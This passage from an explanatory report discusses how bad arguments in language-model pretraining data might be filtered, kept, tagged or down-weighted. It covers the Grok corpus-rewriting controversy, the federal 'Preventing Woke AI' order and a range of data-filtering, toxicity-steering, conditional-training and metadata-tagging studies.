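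Critics objected to who would decide what counts as an error. Days earlier, Grok had generated a reply saying that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this objectively false and said that Grok was repeating the legacy media. Several published counts matched the reply on deaths, although totals depend on which attacks are classed as political. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the plan to the rewriting of history in Orwell's *1984*. A model that corrects its own training text can also pass its mistakes on to its successor, as in a repeated filtering cycle.

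In July 2025 Musk said that xAI was being more selective about the data for its next base model, and in October the company launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. As of December 2026, xAI does not appear to have published an account of a fully rewritten corpus, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the plan it carried out. Tests of Grok have given mixed results. Grok 4 leaned left in Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's test, and the two versions of Grok that Phan and colleagues tested ranked first and last among the seven leading models they compared with Qwen3-14B.

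In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool and bars its developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

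The order says that officials and the public need accurate answers, and that some developers put other goals first. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. The order covers only what the government buys, and its supporters can argue that any customer may set requirements. Opponents reply that a customer this large can influence the models everyone uses. They also point out that the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out but names no conservative counterpart. Senator Edward Markey urged AI companies to resist the order as an attack on free speech.

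The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance relies heavily on documents from the seller, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses, and sets no single pass mark for neutrality.

The two principles could conflict. Fulay and colleagues' results suggest that training a model to be truthful can make it less neutral, at least on the political statements they used to measure neutrality. If the cause is a bias in the model, a developer can correct it and satisfy both principles. But if one side's claims on some topic are less accurate, a truthful model will look partisan on that topic. An argument filter could also introduce an unintended slant, which the order's ban on intentionally encoded judgements might not cover.

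## Keeping the bad arguments: unfiltered and labelled training text

Every filter deletes text by somebody's standard, stated or not. A developer could avoid this by keeping all the text, either unlabelled or with the weak arguments labelled as weak. Large models tolerate much more bad text than developers used to assume, and labels can provide much of a filter's benefit without losing any text. But nobody appears to have tested either approach on arguments, and a label can have the same bias as a filter.

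### Training on everything

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026), Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University asked which version of the web produces the best model when computing power is no object. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it:

| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left |
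|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these rules and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

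They trained models with 15 million to one billion parameters on each version, repeating the text many times. Then they measured how well each model predicted three collections of fairly clean text, including FineWeb-Edu.

With little computing power, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results, and for the smallest model it seemed unlikely ever to match the four lighter filters. But for models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training, the unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss, meaning that these models predicted clean text better than models trained only on pages a filter had approved.

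Much of this is due to quantity. The DCLM-Baseline version contained only about 14 million tokens, and a model learns less from each further pass over the same text. To check, the team gave that version 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The unfiltered sample still gave better results with large enough models, but it was almost seven times as large. The experiment therefore mainly shows that once a developer runs out of new high-quality text, training on more text works better than repeating the high-quality text.

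Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added junk text. Random strings of invented words did little lasting harm to the larger models. Adding web pages with their words in random order eventually improved a model with 330 million parameters, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. In that case, the model had not yet caught up with the one trained without shuffled text when training stopped. A model can still learn from a shuffled page about France that "France" and "Paris" tend to occur together. The shuffled pages did make the model worse at predicting the first few words of a document, when it cannot yet tell whether the words are in order.

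### Why filters still pay

The computing power needed to do without a filter rises steeply with the amount of text. A one-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through two billion tokens and ten through ten billion. Mohri and colleagues projected from such results that a model trained on the full pool of 240 trillion tokens would overtake one trained on its RefinedWeb version at about 10³⁰ operations.

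They estimate that the largest training runs so far used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times less than 10³⁰, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so four passes through the full pool at 10³⁰ operations would mean training a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The projection is also very rough, because it extends a trend to 24,000 times the largest sample tested and compares the pool only with RefinedWeb, not with the output of a quality classifier.

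Below that level, a developer can't train on everything enough times to benefit, and each page of spam takes the place of a better page, so filters still help in ordinary training runs. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on a random selection of the same size.

That supports filtering, but not filtering as strictly as possible. Leo Gao found in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) that aggressive filtering could make a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. He suggests this happens because a quality score only approximates what the developer wants. Mild filtering mostly removes text that is bad by any standard, but very strict filtering favours whatever raises the score, as in the Apple experiments, where the strictest filters chose the pages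 least like the ordinary web. An argument score would be especially vulnerable to this problem, since even the best model in Ocampo and colleagues' test only partly reproduced the human ranking.

### False text that looks like good text

Mohri and colleagues make an exception for false text that looks just like good text, which matters a great deal for arguments. They expect that a model which often reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" will learn the wrong capital, however large it is. A big model can learn spam and shuffled words separately because they look different from good text, but a false sentence like this one does not.

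Their mathematical model supports the same conclusion. It is a simple linear model that has to learn several tasks, some useful and some not. The useless tasks don't increase its error if its capacity is at least equal to the number of tasks. With less capacity, the tasks compete for it and the error grows. However, the proof assumes that the inputs for different tasks never overlap, so each input identifies its task. A fluent fallacy violates this assumption. For example, when the coffee story is reworded as a medical reference work, nothing in its style marks it as weak evidence.

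The team argues that harmful text of this kind is rare. They had GPT-5 mini read Common Crawl documents that shared keywords with exam questions in four subjects. For astronomy, it found an average of 2.03 documents per question supporting the correct answer and 0.14 contradicting it. In every subject, supporting documents were at least twelve times as common as contradicting ones. But exam facts are an easy case, because few people have a reason to publish the wrong answer. Hasty generalisations about diets, crime or foreigners are probably much more common, although nobody has counted them.

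Even if fluent fallacies do harm, a filter helps only if it can recognise them. A second piece of theory in the paper shows how well it must do so. Suppose a model judges a new case by similar cases in its training text, and a share *p* of those cases is right. If the filter keeps a share *a* of the right cases and a share *b* of the wrong ones, the share that is right afterwards is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*/*a*)

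Filtering improves the mix only if *b* is smaller than *a*. For appeals to authority, the two may be almost equal. The detector trained on *Argotario* wrongly flagged 78.8% of sound appeals. If it also caught 80% of the fallacious ones, and three quarters of all appeals were sound before filtering, the sound share would rise only from 75% to 76%, and the filter would delete about four fifths of each kind.

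### Junk that does harm

Other experiments found that bad text can damage a model's reasoning. Xing, Hong and colleagues started from four models that developers had already trained and tuned, and trained them further on posts from Twitter, now X. The study, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), defined junk in two ways:

- *By engagement.* Junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The comparison posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none.
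- *By content.* GPT-4o-mini picked out posts with superficial topics, such as conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims, or an attention-seeking style. Its labels matched those of three graduate students 76% of the time.

Each model was trained on about 1.2 million tokens of posts and then briefly instruction-tuned. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the harder half of ARC when it reasoned step by step. Without any posts, it scored 77.2%.

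| Share of junk in the posts | Junk defined by engagement | Junk defined by content |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

Training on short, popular posts steadily damaged the model. It gave most of its wrong answers without any reasoning. After further tuning on 50,000 examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk posts, the model still scored 17.3 points below its original level.

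Conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims resemble bad arguments more closely, and they did much less harm. When one fifth of the posts were better, the harm disappeared. This fits the Stanford finding that bad text does little harm to large models as long as they also get enough good text.

Length explains part of the engagement result, since a model trained on very short posts may just learn to answer briefly. The gap between junk and comparison posts was 10.0 points when Xing and colleagues selected posts by length alone, and 16.6 points when they selected by popularity alone. The popularity gap is harder to explain. Popularity correlated only weakly with the content labels, so an argument-quality filter might well miss whatever made the popular posts harmful.

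However, the experiment is a poor guide to pretraining. The models were trained on the junk just before tuning, and at the highest dose it was the only text used at that stage. In a pretraining corpus, it would be mixed with trillions of other tokens. The Stanford study is limited too, because it mostly measured how well models predict text, and a model could get better at that without reasoning any better. Neither study shows what happens when a model is trained from the start on many bad arguments mixed with good ones.

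### Learning from bad examples

Bad arguments are also useful as training text, because people will ask a model whether such arguments hold up. To answer well, the model has to recognise what is wrong, and it can learn the difference between a sound generalisation and a hasty one only if it has seen both. A page that refutes a fallacy also usually repeats it first, so a careless filter would delete the refutation too.

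Supporters of filtering can reply that a developer could teach the model about fallacies later, from a small set of labelled examples, as schools do. Even a strict filter would also miss some bad arguments, so pretraining would still include them. But a few examples, or late ones, may not be enough.

The nearest evidence concerns toxic language. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) that removing toxic text from pretraining data made models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at identifying it. Filtering for quality also made models worse at identifying toxicity, and it made their output more toxic.

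Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, in which researchers find a direction in a model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text and push the activity toward the harmless side while the model writes. The table shows how toxic the models' output was on a scale from 0 to 100.

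| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it lost less of its ability to predict ordinary text. The benefit was largest when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and shrank at higher percentages.

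Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts than internal dimensions, so it has to store some of them in overlapping directions. The team measures the overlap of concept *i* with the others as

*E*ᵢ = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares one completely. In a tiny test model with four dimensions and twelve features, a rare feature overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell sharply as the team added more examples of it. Pushing a model away from a concept with little overlap disturbs less of everything else.

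If arguments work the same way, a model trained on few fallacies might represent "fallacious" in much the same direction as "informal" or "angry". Steering it away from fallacies would then also steer it away from informal or angry writing. That would be a reason to keep some bad arguments in the corpus.

But toxicity often shows in single words, while fallacies seldom do, so it isn't clear that models have a single direction for fallacies. A developer would also need labelled examples to find one. If the labels came from a detector that only recognises argument schemes, the direction would represent appeals to authority in general, and steering would suppress the good ones too.

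### Labelling text instead of deleting it

A developer who keeps bad arguments in the training text can still label them. In conditional training, a program puts a tag in front of each piece of text, and the model learns to predict the text given the tag. When someone uses the model, a tag for good text goes at the start of its answer.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared this method, conditional training, with filtering. They trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, and used an automatic score to tag each sentence or line of code as good or bad. They ran separate experiments on toxic language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training, about thirteen times lower.

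Filtering also greatly reduced the unwanted text, and for Python code it did slightly better than tagging. But on personal information and Python code, filtering moved the model's output furthest of all the methods from that of a much stronger model, which the team took as a loss of general ability. Tagged models mostly kept the abilities of ordinary ones, though filtering did better on a programming test. Tagging from the start also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by tuning with tags. The bad text remains in the model, and with every method the team could still find prompts that brought out more of it.

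Tagging arguments by quality, instead of deleting the bad ones, would leave dialect, testimony and unusual forms of argument in the corpus, so the model could still learn to understand them. But a model that learned its tags perfectly would write just like a model trained on a filtered corpus when prompted for good text, so its output would have the same biases. If ModernBERT supplied the tags, for example, sound appeals to experts would become rarer in the model's output, as they would with deletion.

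Tags could make bias against a dialect worse than a filter would. If the rater gives the dialect low scores, the model will train on millions of examples in which the dialect follows a tag that means "bad", whereas a filter would only keep the model from learning it. But someone who discovers the bias can change or drop the tag when using the model, while deleted text can't be restored until the next training run.

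A written critique may carry less of this bias than a single label. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate documents for style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, and to write a critique of one or two sentences. Either an overall label or the critique was then placed in front of the document. A model of 7.5 billion parameters trained from scratch averaged 48.7% on eight benchmarks when part of the corpus was labelled, against 43.1% without labels. In a separate test that continued training from an existing model, training with critiques gave an average of 55.7%, against 53.1% with labels.

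A critique of the coffee story could assess style and logic separately, describing the story as clearly written but reliant on one person's experience. However, Cui and colleagues did not ask for comments on logic, and the largest gains were in mathematics and code. They describe the quality signal as noisier on Common Crawl, where most everyday arguments are found.

### Tagging the source

The tag can be a page's source rather than a judgement of its quality. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. They left the domain out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. It also did slightly better than a model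 trained on text chosen by a quality classifier.

Adding a tag to the prompt also changed the trained model's answers. It answered 60.9% of questions on a common-sense test correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan. Even an invented address with a suitable name could help. Gao and colleagues found that scrambled addresses still helped training, which suggests that the tag mainly helps by grouping text from the same source.

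Tagging arguments by source doesn't require a rubric, so it can't add a labelling model's taste for polish or its political slant. But it encourages the model to learn the reputation of sources instead of the quality of arguments. A developer who asks for Wikipedia-style text will get Wikipedia's standards, including its gaps, and a good argument on an obscure forum will get the same tag as everything else on that forum. The source is also a poor guide to any particular argument, since a respected newspaper prints weak opinion pieces and a forum may host a careful blind trial of coffee.

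Detailed tags seem to speed up learning more than coarse ones. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that a model trained with detailed tags on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion, while coarse tags made no noticeable difference. A simple good-or-bad tag for arguments might therefore help control a model's output but not speed up its learning.

### Giving weak text less weight

Another option is to keep every document but let the weaker ones count for less. In the version that Korbak and colleagues tested, each sentence's contribution to training is multiplied by

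exp(*R* / *β*)

where *R* is the sentence's score and *β* controls how much the score matters. A large *β* treats all text almost equally, and a small one comes close to deleting whatever scores poorly.

This weighting reduces the effect of a rater's bias but doesn't change its direction. If a rater scores one side of a debate 0.2 standard deviations too low and *β* is one standard deviation, arguments on that side get 82% of the weight of otherwise equal arguments on the other. A filter that keeps the top tenth would leave that side with only 71% as many pages as its opponents.

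In practice the method reduced unwanted text only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable, and a more elaborate version did no better. One weakness is that training gives the model no information about why some text counts for less, so it still learns to imitate that text, only more slowly. Those experiments used very small models and weighted individual sentences. Sampling whole documents in proportion to a score, as in *QuRating*, has worked better, so reweighting may still be worth testing on arguments.

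### Recording claims as somebody's statement

All of these methods need a score or a source label to show how far to trust a text. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called Scientist AI, which would leave that judgement to the model. The design is mainly meant to prevent a model from developing its own goals, but the way it handles text would also work for bad arguments.

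A program would first rewrite ordinary text as a record of who claimed what. The coffee story would become something like "a forum user wrote in May that giving up coffee cures headaches". That record is true whether or not the claim is. The claim itself would be a separate statement, and the model would have to estimate how likely it is to be true. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would enter the data as facts. Published scientific theories would also count as claims, so the model could doubt a consensus if the measurements contradicted it.

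During training, the model would have to explain why people wrote what they did. The possible explanations must always include that the claim is true, along with others such as a mistake or a wish to persuade. A fact that explains many independent records becomes more probable.

Keeping and labelling all the text would remove rater bias, since nobody would decide in advance which arguments are good. Arguments would gain no advantage from polished prose, and no group's writing would be removed. Bengio and colleagues would also record value judgements, such as "torture is wrong", as somebody's statement, and they do not promise convergence on moral truth.

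The source material would still be biased. Suppose that people are twice as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. If ten people make it independently, the odds that it is true should be multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds should only double. A model that mistook copying for independent testimony would rate the claims repeated most often on the web as the most likely to be true, and would give little weight to people who publish little. The result also depends on the model's starting assumptions about which sources tend to be right.

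The design is still a proposal. Bengio and colleagues list what the rewriting program must achieve but don't provide one, and they assume that the model will favour factual explanations over imitation. Converting trillions of tokens would be a large job, and a program identifying every claim in a sarcastic post would make mistakes.

### Several raters with different standards

A developer could also use several raters who disagree about what makes a good argument (for example, one who requires explicit premises and one who accepts testimony) and delete only the text that all of them reject. This would apply the perspectivist idea to filtering.

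The benefit of using several raters depends on how different their mistakes are. Suppose three raters each catch 80% of fallacies and wrongly flag 30% of sound arguments. If their decisions are independent, all three will flag only 2.7% of the sound arguments, but also only 51% of the fallacies. If they always agree, the figures stay at 30% and 80%. Language models are likely to be closer to the second case, since two models from different companies produced argument rankings that correlated at 0.83. Ratings from one model given three different prompts would probably differ even less.

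Using several raters can therefore cancel out their individual quirks, but not the standards they share. Human ratings from a wider range of people would help more, but few datasets contain them.

Raters could also supply tags instead of votes. A document might carry tags from all three, so that the model learns what each kind of reader finds convincing, and a user could ask for an argument that meets one standard or all of them. This would preserve disagreements that an average hides. Someone would still have to choose a default standard, and most users will never ask for a different one. As of December 2026, no published pretraining run appears to have used argument raters with deliberately different standards.
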